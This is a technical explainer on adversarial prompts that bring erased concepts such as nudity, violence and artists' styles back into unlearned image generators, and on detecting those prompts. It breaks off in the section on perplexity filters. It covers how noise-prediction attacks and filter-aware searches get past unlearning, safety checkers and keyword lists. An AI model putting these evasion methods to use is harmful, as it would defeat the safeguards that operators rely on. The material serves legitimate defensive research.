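# Adversarial prompts against unlearned image generators: why they can pass as legitimate prompts, and how they can be detected

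## What does it mean for an image generator to unlearn a concept, and what is an attack on it?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, step by step, guided by a written prompt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that most published attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion, whose developers released its code and weights (the numbers set during training). The developers trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web and chose to keep those that the dataset's makers had marked as inappropriate. As a result, the model can draw nudity and violence and imitate living painters named in the prompt.

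Unlearning, or concept erasure, means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. An adversarial prompt is a prompt meant to make the model produce that concept anyway.

### How the model makes a picture

Generation starts with the text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, the prompt embedding. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with captions. A second network, the denoiser, which is a type called a U-Net, receives random noise, the embedding and the current step number, and predicts the noise in its input. The program subtracts part of the predicted noise from that input, feeds the slightly cleaner result back in, and repeats, typically around 50 times.

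In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation this procedure requires by running it on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. In models with this design, such as Stable Diffusion, a decoder then expands the compressed result into the finished image.

The prompt influences the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the prompt embedding by two learned matrices to give every token a "key" and a "value". It compares the keys with features of the half-finished picture to produce an attention map, which records how strongly each token affects each region, and then mixes the values into the picture in those proportions. In classifier-free guidance, the program also runs the denoiser twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the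 difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Two of the unlearning methods below reuse this difference.

Training runs in the opposite direction, from pictures to noise. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe. The trainers take a picture x₀, draw random noise ε, pick a step t, and mix the two:

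x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t shrinks as t grows, so that x_t is nearly the clean picture at the first steps and nearly pure noise at the last. Because the trainers know which noise they added, they can mark the denoiser's prediction against it. They adjust the weights to make the following quantity small:

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy picture (in compressed form, for Stable Diffusion), and c is the prompt embedding of the picture's caption. ε_θ(x_t | c) is the noise that the denoiser, with weights θ, predicts from that picture and caption. The squared double bars give the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, and E averages it over captioned pictures, steps and draws of noise. The result is the noise-prediction error. A caption that fits the picture tends to lower this error, and noise-prediction attacks, one family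 of attacks on unlearned models, depend on that.

### Four ways to take a concept out

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on cleaner data, but this takes a lot of computation. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images from the training data and used 150,000 GPU-hours to train the new model, which still produced a good deal of nudity when researchers tested it. Methods that edit an existing model take minutes or hours.

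Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the denoiser, that is, trains it a little further. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the new denoiser so that, when the prompt is the concept's name c, it outputs

ε_orig(x_t) − η · [ε_orig(x_t | c) − ε_orig(x_t)],

which is the original model's prediction without any prompt, pushed away from the concept with strength η. The method needs only the name of the concept and no collection of pictures.

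*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also fine-tunes only the denoiser, but its objective leaves out the noise-prediction error. It uses reference pictures of the concept and pushes the attention maps of the concept's tokens towards zero, until those tokens have little influence on any region of the picture. This can take as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which removes a concept without any training. UCE solves an equation for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. With these matrices, the embedding of an unwanted phrase produces the output that a substitute phrase used to produce, while protected phrases keep their old outputs. The substitute for a painter's name can be "art", and the substitute for nudity is the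 empty prompt.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction at each step, computed from a fixed text that lists unwanted content, and steers the picture away from that content where the user's prompt would lead towards it. SLD counts as unlearning only in a loose sense, because it works only at inference, while the model is making a picture, and doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who runs the model without the extra code gets the original behaviour back.

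None of these four methods changes the text encoder. ESD and Forget-Me-Not retrain parts of the denoiser, UCE rewrites two matrices in each of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and SLD changes the arithmetic between steps. A prompt that names the erased concept therefore has the same embedding before and after unlearning. Other methods can change the text encoder. One is AdvUnlearn, which adds adversarial prompts to the unlearning process. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) applies it to the text encoder, where it best resists attack.

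These early methods are still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD and UCE for comparison. But the generators have changed. Stable Diffusion 3 and other recent models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the noisy picture) instead of the noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) judged ESD as published to be incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies ESD's loss to velocity predictions instead, so the idea carries over to the newer models, although success rates measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not.

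### Unsafe content, styles and objects

The goal of unlearning depends on the kind of concept. An operator who removes nudity wants the model never to generate it, even from prompts that don't mention it. An operator who erases a painter's style usually wants a narrower change, in which the style disappears when a user names the painter but similar styles remain.

Gandikota and colleagues built two versions of ESD. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, whose effect depends on the words in the prompt, and suits removing styles. ESD-u tunes the rest of the denoiser and suits removing nudity and objects. When they used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed features of that style from images in other artists' styles.

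The usual test set for unsafe content is I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues published together with SLD. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched an online gallery with 26 keywords for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and collected the prompts behind the resulting pictures. Many of these prompts look harmless. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them, but 39% of the images Stable Diffusion generated from the full set were inappropriate.

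On the same prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from the retrained version 2.0 and 134 from ESD-u. Raising the strength η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%. It also increased the drop in a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures from 7% to 34%.

Styles are harder to measure because people disagree about them. In the ESD paper's study, 13 participants compared a picture with five genuine works by an artist and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely it was to be by the same artist. Real works by the artist averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above genuine works by similar artists, and ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12.

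Object erasure is simple to test because objects have clear names and classifiers for them already exist. Across ten object classes, the share of pictures that a standard classifier assigned to the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. It fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches, because the method tended to remove crosses and leave the buildings. Erasing one class also lowered accuracy on the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average.

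A low count on such a test doesn't show what has changed inside the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, suggest that unlearning may make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or may interfere with the internal guidance that leads from a prompt to the concept. In the second case, the denoiser could still generate the concept if guided to it in a different way.

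The methods' own definitions differ in a similar way. ESD is derived from the goal of making pictures of the concept improbable under any prompt. Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating the concept's prompts from its visual content, which doesn't cover other prompts.

Even ESD's training target covers only the prompt that names the concept. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion's noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but only a little for "sexual" and "erotic". *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports the same weakness in closed-form edits such as UCE, which represent a concept by a few short prompts that name it and so miss paraphrases.

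### What an attack is, and who controls the model

An unlearned model can fail on a paraphrase even when no one is attacking it. An adversarial prompt is one that someone has selected because it makes the model fail. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) study attacks that make a small change to an ordinary prompt to bring back the concept, style or object that an unlearned model should no longer produce.

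Li and colleagues tested an ESD model on prompts for which the original model always produced nudity. The ESD model still did so for 20.42% of the prompts as written, and for 76.05% after an attack had modified them. The researchers had some interest in a high number because they were comparing ESD with their own defence. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ESD paper's claim that users cannot circumvent erasure even if they have the weights. The claim is right in that erasure has no switch to turn off, but it did not account for users who search for a prompt that gets around the erasure.

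That search depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how any change in the prompt affects the denoiser's predictions. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and look at the resulting images.

Someone who downloads a model has white-box access to it and full control over the software around it. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that examines each finished picture and returns a black image if it finds something unsafe, but users can easily disable it because the code is open. They can also remove SLD or a prompt filter, which accepts or rejects a prompt before the model makes an image. Unlearning is the only barrier left in this setting, because it changes the model's weights. But it offers little protection if the original model is also available for download, since the user can run that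 instead.

In a hosted service, the operator runs the model and sends back only pictures. Users cannot remove the operator's filters, and they may not control the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Not controlling the seed makes an attack harder, because a prompt that works from one starting point may fail from another. The operator can also withhold a finished image. Operators may not always use these powers, though. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found that a public gallery site was generating, apparently without restriction, pictures that the bundled safety checker would have blocked.

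An operator who does want to catch adversarial prompts has four places to look:

- **The words.** A filter can compare the prompt with a list of banned terms, pass it to a text classifier, or measure its perplexity, meaning how improbable a language model finds the text. Gibberish scores high.
- **The prompt embedding.** A detector can examine the vectors that the denoiser is about to receive, which may lie close to a forbidden concept even when the spelling does not.
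- **The denoising process.** While the picture takes shape, the operator can record the noise predictions and attention maps at each step.
- **The finished image.** A classifier can look for the forbidden content itself, however the prompt was worded.

Checks on the prompt's words or embedding stop a request before any denoising is done. An image classifier requires a full generation for each check, but to evade it, the attacker has to hide the content that the attack was meant to produce.

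Banning words is a weak defence even against ordinary users, judging by the 1.5% toxicity figure for I2P. Zhang and colleagues add that deleting the tokens of one person's name from the model's vocabulary can spoil pictures of someone else who shares part of that name.

### How researchers keep score

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the forbidden concept appears in the image. People rarely check the images. For nudity, most papers use NudeNet, an open-source detector of exposed body parts, and count a success when it detects one. For objects, papers usually use a general image classifier such as ResNet-50, which sorts images into a thousand categories.

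An ASR therefore depends on its classifier's errors and definitions. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet gave too many false positives for one type of body part and checked those images by hand. Schramowski and colleagues combined NudeNet with Q16, a broader detector of inappropriate images. With SLD at its strongest setting, the two classifiers still flagged 9% of images made from I2P prompts, but the researchers estimated the classifiers' false positive rate at about the same level, so the true rate may be close to zero. Schramowski and colleagues counted only NudeNet's detections of exposed genitalia, while Gandikota and colleagues also counted other exposed body parts. The same images could therefore produce two different rates, so comparing papers is risky unless they use the same classifier, settings and prompts.

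Evaluating detectors requires other measures. Most detectors give each prompt a score and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, adversarial and benign, that the detector classifies correctly. It is simple to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when adversarial prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that accepts every prompt is 99.99% accurate.

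AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are. It also does not depend on the threshold, so it does not measure performance at the particular threshold an operator would have to use.

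The false positive rate at 95% detection fills that gap. It is the share of benign prompts that a detector wrongly rejects when the tester sets its threshold to catch 95% of adversarial prompts. Even a low rate can make a detector unusable when most prompts are benign. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector has a false positive rate of 1% at that threshold. The detector will catch 95 adversarial prompts and reject 9,999 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it rejects will be adversarial.

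All of these figures measure a detector's performance on the attacks in the test set, whose designers usually didn't know about the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and looks for prompts that both bring the concept back and pass the check. Knowing about the defence is different from having white-box access to the generator. An attacker may have all the image model's weights but know nothing about the filter in front of it, or know exactly how the filter works but see only the images the service returns. A detector that catches 95% of existing adversarial prompts may catch far fewer once attackers select prompts to evade it.

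## Why does a prompt that minimises noise-prediction error act like a legitimate caption?

A noise-prediction attack minimises the same kind of error as training, but it changes the prompt instead of the denoiser's weights. The attacker takes a picture that shows the erased concept and selects a prompt that lets the unlearned model accurately predict the noise in that picture. A fitting caption also leads to accurate predictions. Research on using image generators as classifiers describes this similarity mathematically, which makes its limits easier to identify.

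### From prediction error to the probability of a caption

An image generator normally turns a caption into a picture. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) instead used one to find which of several captions best fits a given picture. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, needs no extra training. It adds noise to the picture and runs the denoiser once with each caption. It repeats this for many draws of noise at many steps, then chooses the caption with the lowest average noise-prediction error.

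The justification is Bayes' rule. Write x for the picture and c₁, c₂ and so on for the candidate captions. The probability that caption c_i belongs to the picture is

p(c_i | x) = p(c_i) · p(x | c_i) / Σ_j p(c_j) · p(x | c_j)

Here the likelihood, p(x | c_i), is how probable the picture is as an output of the model when c_i is the prompt. The prior, p(c_i), is the probability of the caption before anyone looks at the picture. The sum over all the candidates makes their probabilities add up to one.

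Computing the likelihood of a diffusion model exactly is not feasible, because it would mean adding up every path that leads from noise to the picture. Training therefore relies on a lower bound on the logarithm of the likelihood. Each denoising step is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose log-probability falls with the squared distance from its centre. As a result, the bound is roughly a constant minus a weighted sum of squared noise-prediction errors. Li and colleagues weighted all steps equally, dropped one small term, and used the bound as if it were the log-likelihood itself. Writing e(c) for the noise-prediction error on the picture under caption c, this gives

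p(x | c) ∝ exp(−e(c))

They also gave every caption the same prior. The priors then cancel out of Bayes' rule, which leaves

p(c_i | x) ≈ exp(−e(c_i)) / Σ_j exp(−e(c_j))

As an invented example, suppose the error on a picture is 10.0 under its true caption, 10.2 under an adversarial prompt and 13.0 under an unrelated prompt. The gaps from the lowest error are 0, 0.2 and 3.0, and the exponentials of the negative gaps are 1, 0.82 and 0.05. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives shares of about 54%, 44% and 3%. The adversarial prompt is almost as good a caption as the true one, and the unrelated prompt is much worse.

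Only the gaps between the errors matter, so errors of 110.0, 110.2 and 113.0 would give the same shares. Li and colleagues used this because the error under a single caption varies greatly from one draw of noise to the next, while the gap between two captions on the same draw is much steadier. They illustrated this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog and two captions, one naming that breed and the other naming the Samoyed.

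The order of the captions is more reliable than the percentages, which depend on the approximations above and on the scale of the error. If all three errors in the example were half as large, the shares would be about 47%, 43% and 10%, but the order would be the same.

The method is accurate enough to show that noise-prediction error carries information about what a picture contains. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, Li and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy with a diffusion model trained on those categories. With Stable Diffusion, which had no such training, the method was less accurate than the best dedicated classifiers.

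### The same loss with the prompt as the variable

Diffusion Classifier chooses from a short list. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang and colleagues removed the list and let the caption be any prompt. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, appeared in 2023 and was part of the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. The attacker supplies a target picture that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt c′ that has the highest probability given that picture, according to the unlearned model. After simplification, the goal is to choose c′ so as to minimise

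E‖ε − ε_θ*(x_t | c′)‖²

where θ* stands for the weights of the unlearned model and x_t is the target picture with noise added. This is the training loss from the previous section. The prompt now varies instead of the weights, and the average covers one picture instead of the whole training set.

Zhang and colleagues reached this formula through an upper bound, which they describe as tight when there are only two classes, the wanted prompt and everything else. But the simplification loses nothing with any number of rival captions, as long as they stay fixed. Their exponentials then add up to a constant K, and the adversarial prompt's share is exp(−e) / (exp(−e) + K). That share rises whenever the error e falls, whatever K is, so an attacker can ignore the rivals and just minimise the error.

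Judged by the denoiser's predictions, a prompt with a low error is a good caption of the target picture. In an unlearned model it may even be a better caption than an accurate description, because ESD's training should raise the error when the prompt names the concept and the picture shows it. Suppose that in the invented example unlearning raises the true caption's error from 10.0 to 12.5 and leaves the other two errors unchanged. The true caption's share drops from 54% to 9%, and the adversarial prompt's share rises from 44% to 86%, so the adversarial prompt now has the largest share, as the true caption did before unlearning.

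Earlier attacks needed a second image model or a separate image classifier to guide the search. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the target picture instead, and that picture doesn't have to come from the original model. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with target pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack succeeded 73.94% of the time for nudity, compared with 76.05% with pictures from version 1.4. For churches, the rate was 60% in both cases. An operator therefore gains little against this attack by withholding the original model. Withholding the unlearned model's weights is a more serious obstacle, because the attacker needs them to compute the error.

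In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead aim to make the unlearned model's noise predictions under the adversarial prompt match those the original model makes under a plain prompt for the unwanted content. The two goals would be the same if the original model predicted the noise perfectly. It doesn't, so matching its predictions also means copying its imperfections, as Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

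### Where the likeness ends

Equal priors make sense for a list of dog breeds, but much less sense for all the strings someone could type into a prompt box. People often ask for a dog on a beach and almost never enter a particular jumble of word fragments, but a uniform prior gives both the same probability.

A realistic prior would change the result a great deal. If users were a thousand times less likely to write the adversarial prompt than either of the others, its share under the original errors of 10.0, 10.2 and 13.0 would fall from 44% to less than 0.1%, and the true caption's would rise to 95%. A prior would add a penalty of −log p(c′) to the error. For a prompt a thousand times less likely than its rivals, this penalty is about 6.9 higher, far more than the gap of 0.2 between the adversarial prompt and the true caption. The objective omits this penalty, which is closely related to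 perplexity, the measure that some prompt filters use.

Without that term, the objective neither rewards nor penalises plausible language. It measures only the prompt's effect on the noise predictions, so a string of fragments can satisfy it, and so can an ordinary word that unlearning missed. The *AEGIS* measurements suggest that "erotic" is such a word for ESD.

Another difference is that people wrote ordinary captions to describe pictures, and training then adjusted the denoiser's weights until those captions gave low error across an enormous collection. A caption that says "church" has to work for many churches. UnlearnDiffAtk fits its prompt to a single target picture after training, so the prompt may fail on other pictures of the same concept or with another random seed.

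A prompt can act like a legitimate caption and still be an unacceptable request. Benign prompts and noise-prediction attacks both fit some picture well, but an attack fits a forbidden picture, so it is still a request for that picture.

Prompt filters therefore cannot rely on noise-prediction error alone to detect adversarial prompts. The error is measured against a particular picture, and a filter that runs before generation has only the prompt. The operator could use stored pictures of the forbidden concept, but that would take many runs of the denoiser for each request. Even then, a low error alone would not distinguish an adversarial prompt from a legitimate caption, because every fitting caption has a low error. A filter has to look for something the objective does not control, such as the wording, or for a side effect of the search.

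### What the attack achieved in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested UnlearnDiffAtk on unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported the success rates below. Each rate "with attack" includes the prompts that already brought the concept back without an attack.

| Erased concept | Test prompts | Unlearning method | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
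| Nudity | 142 | SLD | 33.10% | 82.39% |
| Nudity | 142 | Forget-Me-Not | 88.03% | 97.89% |
| Violence | 756 | ESD | 27.12% | 80.82% |
| Van Gogh's style | 50 | ESD | 2% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style | 50 | UCE | 62% | 94% |
| Church | 50 | ESD | 14% | 60% |
| Church | 50 | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 96% |
| Garbage truck | 50 | ESD | 2% | 24% |

The nudity and violence prompts come from I2P. ESD's two nudity rates match those in *AEGIS* to the second decimal, so the two sets of figures probably come from a single measurement. ESD failed on 29 of 142 prompts without an attack and on 108 with one. The attack therefore made ESD fail on 79 of the 113 prompts it had handled correctly, or 70%.

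Forget-Me-Not failed on 125 of the same 142 prompts before any attack. The attack added only 14 failures, so the 97.89% rate reflects the unlearning more than the attack. UCE's result on Van Gogh's style is similar. ESD was the most resistant method in most of these tests, so it is the better case for judging what the attack contributes.

The figures for style depend heavily on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that sorts paintings into 129 styles, and the table counts a success only when Van Gogh is its top prediction. If a success only requires Van Gogh to be among the top three predictions, ESD's rate is 16% without an attack and 76% with one. With 50 prompts, each prompt changes a rate by two percentage points, so small differences in the style and object rows mean little.

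The choice between the two objectives made little difference. Prompting4Debugging reached 69.71% on ESD for nudity and did slightly better than UnlearnDiffAtk in some other tests. UnlearnDiffAtk's main advantage was its shorter computing time. On I2P prompts, it averaged 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, compared with 35 for Prompting4Debugging.

In a control experiment in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues added random text to the 142 nudity prompts, with as many tries as the real attack had steps. ESD failed on 82 of them (57.75%), 53 more than when the prompts were unchanged. Minimising the error produced 79 more failures than the unchanged prompts did. Much of ESD's weakness in this test was therefore a general sensitivity to changes in wording, and only the rest required a search for low error. A detector that catches only optimised prompts would miss users who keep trying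 variations.

The same experiment also ran unchanged prompts with random seeds, which gave 14.01%. This is the average over all tries, not the share of prompts that would have failed at least once.

Attackers may not have the weights of a hosted model, so it matters to hosted services whether a prompt found on one model works on another. Zhang and colleagues took nudity prompts found against ESD and tried them on three Forget-Me-Not models. The success rates were 81.69% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 39.44% on version 2.0 and 49.30% on version 2.1. The first rate is lower than the 88.03% that Forget-Me-Not scored with no attack, and the other two are reported without an unattacked rate for comparison. The prompts therefore often coincided with a failure on a different model, but these results don't show how often they caused it.

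Beerens and colleagues later tested UnlearnDiffAtk under different conditions and measured much lower rates. On ESD it reached 5.4% for Van Gogh's style, 4.8% for churches and 19.2% for nudity. The last two are below the 20.2% and 49.2% that they measured without an attack. In their tests UnlearnDiffAtk did not start from a full I2P prompt, and each adversarial prompt had to produce ten images, so a single successful image was not enough. They also judged the images with a diffusion classifier instead of NudeNet or ResNet-50. They had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a rival attack, but the conditions alone could explain much of the difference. The 2023 rates are best read as the share of particular prompts for which an attack could succeed on an early unlearned model, not as the chance that one adversarial prompt works every time.

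### Why unlearned models leave room for such prompts

A noise-prediction attack can succeed only if the denoiser can still generate the concept and some prompt makes it do so. Several groups have tested for the first condition without searching for prompts.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) started from pictures of the erased concept. They used inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards, to find starting noise from which the model would produce a given picture. They ran the unlearned model forwards from that noise and checked how closely the result matched the original picture. If unlearning had removed the concept, either the match should be poor or the starting noise should be so unusual that random sampling would almost never produce it.

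They tried this on nine unlearning methods, including ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and AdvUnlearn, and on six concepts, including nudity and the tench, a fish. Not every method had a model for every concept, but in every available combination the unlearned model reproduced the pictures with good average quality.

To test whether the starting noise was unusual, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the distance between its likelihood and that of ordinary random noise. They divided this by the same distance for everyday pictures unrelated to the erased concept. A ratio of 1 means that pictures of the concept start from noise about as ordinary as any other picture's, and thorough unlearning should give a much higher ratio. Many unlearned models had ratios close to the original model's. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and the two groups of pictures still overlapped at that ratio.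 In an artificial example of what real forgetting might look like, the ratio was 43.

They also found that a single picture can have many starting points, and recovered at least ten clearly different ones for each of five pictures per concept. Blocking one starting point would therefore leave others that produce the same picture.

This evidence concerns starting noise, not prompts. Inversion requires the model's weights and a copy of the picture, and someone who has the picture gains little by making it again. Because inversion is so powerful, a good reconstruction may also partly reflect the model's general ability to reproduce pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested this by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. The model could still roughly reproduce the scrambled picture, which it can hardly have learned as a church. But the reconstruction was poor and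 the starting noise was less likely than for the intact picture, so the method distinguishes between pictures that suit the model and those that don't.

Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, reached a similar conclusion by having the original model do the first part of the denoising and the unlearned model do the rest. When the original model did a quarter of the steps, an ESD model completed a picture in Van Gogh's style, and a model produced by another method, Ablating Concepts, completed a dragon in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Sharma and colleagues call this "concealment and not actual forgetting". The evidence is weaker than that from inversion, because the original model had already put some of the concept into the picture before the unlearned model took over. In one exception, the same procedure did not bring back nudity that a method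 called SDD had removed from a model.

A third kind of evidence comes from activity in the denoiser's narrowest layers, where earlier research had found features that correspond to the content of the picture. Beerens and colleagues compared this activity in unlearned models with the activity in the original model when it drew a Van Gogh. When the prompt plainly named Van Gogh, the unlearned models' activity stayed fairly close to the original's, yet the pictures lacked his style. When an adversarial prompt brought the style back, the activity was as far from the original's as it was for unrelated prompts. Beerens and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the denoiser responds to prompt embeddings but does not remove the information. The comparison supports this conclusion but does not settle it, because it covers only one painter and averages over 20 successful prompts.

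Together, the three sets of results suggest that most of the methods tested only disturb the guidance from the prompt, one of the two possibilities Lu and colleagues raised. The results date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly concern Stable Diffusion 1.4, so newer methods could do better.

The other condition is that some prompt leads to the concept. The clearest evidence for this comes from prompt embeddings. Beerens and colleagues took an ESD model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style and examined many embeddings, some close to a plain description of the concept and others far from it. In every region they sampled, they found an embedding that brought the style back. They report the same result for the other unlearned models.

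Beerens and colleagues found that starting points near the plain description of the concept moved away from it during the search for an effective embedding, and more strongly in the unlearned model than in the original. They did not find effective embeddings just outside a small area around the concept's name, which is where one might expect them if unlearning had blocked only that area. This is consistent with ESD's narrow training target, since an embedding in Stable Diffusion consists of tens of thousands of numbers and a few examples of forbidden wording can constrain very little of that space.

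Across six unlearning methods, embeddings chosen directly brought Van Gogh's style back in 91% to 100% of images, compared with 0.8% to 52.8% without an attack. The clearest exception to these high success rates was ScissorHands when it had removed churches, where the rate was 23% or 65%, depending on the objective. According to earlier tests that Beerens and colleagues cite, ScissorHands also degrades the model's pictures more than other methods do, so part of its resistance may come from general damage.

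AdvUnlearn is a separate case because it leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the embedding that the original encoder produced for the concept's name still works. A high success rate with embeddings is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that a user could produce the same embedding by typing a prompt.

That distinction applies to the other methods too. The text encoder can produce only embeddings that correspond to some sequence of tokens, and these are sparse in the full embedding space. Even if there is an effective embedding near every starting point, there may be no effective prompt near a given prompt. For ESD and Van Gogh's style, Beerens and colleagues measured success rates of 99.8% for embeddings, 64% for their own attack with typed prompts and 5.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Having to use real tokens makes the attack harder, and how much harder depends on how well the attacker searches.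 The typed prompts that succeeded in their own attack also had embeddings far from the plain description of the concept, so a filter that measures only closeness to that description could let them through.

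## Do these prompts look legitimate, and can a filter that reads the words catch them?

A prompt filter runs before the denoiser, so it can only check the prompt's text. An adversarial prompt may be called "indistinguishable" from a legitimate one because it contains no forbidden word, because it differs from an ordinary prompt by only a few tokens, or because it reads like natural language. Prompts from noise-prediction attacks often meet the first two criteria, but many don't read like natural language.

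### Forbidden words

The simplest prompt filter is a keyword filter, which rejects any prompt that contains a word on a banned list. It takes very little compute, and the operator can explain every rejection. But it makes crude mistakes, such as rejecting a request for a photo shoot because the list bans "shoot" to block gun violence.

The noise-prediction objective contains no term for banned words, so an attack may or may not use them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, measured how well UnlearnDiffAtk works against a keyword filter. They attacked four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and required every adversarial prompt to avoid a list of banned words, with 23 entries for nudity and 17 for violence. They also excluded test prompts that already produced unsafe images without an attack. Receler, in the table below, is an unlearning method that adds small extra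 components to the denoiser.

| Protected model | Nudity, success after keyword filter | Violence, success after keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 52.0% | 28.5% |
| Receler | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.0% | 35.1% |

Liu and colleagues do not report the corresponding rates without the filter. The nearest comparison comes from the 2023 tests of UnlearnDiffAtk, which broke ESD on 70% of the nudity prompts and 74% of the violence prompts that ESD had handled correctly. Compared with those figures, the filtered rates of 18.5% and 52.4% suggest that the list stops most of the nudity prompts and a smaller share of the violence prompts. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts, and because Liu and colleagues made three images per prompt without stating clearly how many had to be unsafe for an attack to count as a success.

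A keyword filter does much worse against an attacker who knows about it, because banned words make an attack easier but evidently aren't necessary. Liu and colleagues' attack penalises listed words, and the list blocked only 2% of its prompts. When they removed the penalty, the list blocked 87%.

Styles and objects are a different case because the original prompt often names the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk keeps that prompt and adds tokens to it. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on prompts related to Van Gogh and on prompts that GPT-4 wrote for each object class. A list containing the painter's name or the word "church" could reject many of these prompts regardless of the added tokens, so a high success rate on them doesn't show that the attack would get past even a short word list.

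A keyword filter refuses any prompt that names the erased concept, including harmless requests for the street outside the Van Gogh Museum or a café opposite a church. An unlearned model can accept such prompts and draw something else in place of the concept. Few operators would accept a filter that blocks every mention of an object as common as a church. An attacker may also be able to describe the concept without naming it, so the filter works better against careless attacks than determined ones.

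### A few added tokens

Zhang and colleagues limited UnlearnDiffAtk to five added tokens for nudity, violence and illegal activity, and to three for styles and objects. These tokens, which may be no longer than a short phrase, go in front of the original prompt and leave its wording unchanged.

The change is small compared with the original prompt, but the filter receives only the finished text, so it cannot count the added tokens. A person reading that text might well notice an odd opening followed by an ordinary request. Small changes therefore make a prompt similar to a legitimate one without making the two hard to tell apart.

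Removing the opening words would not be reliable either. When Zhang and colleagues moved the added tokens from the start of the prompt to the end, the success rate against ESD fell from 76% to 67%. With the tokens in the middle, it was 68%. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) presents a defence for chat models that looks for adversarial text added to the end of a message and removes it before the model reads it. A similar defence for image generators would have to examine the whole prompt.

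Adding only a few tokens helps the attacker in one way, because a short anomaly in a long prompt is harder to detect with any filter that averages over the whole text.

### Natural language and perplexity

A perplexity filter tries to detect text that people would be unlikely to write. A language model reads the prompt from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens w₁, …, w_n, the perplexity is

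PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w₁, …, w_{i−1}))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

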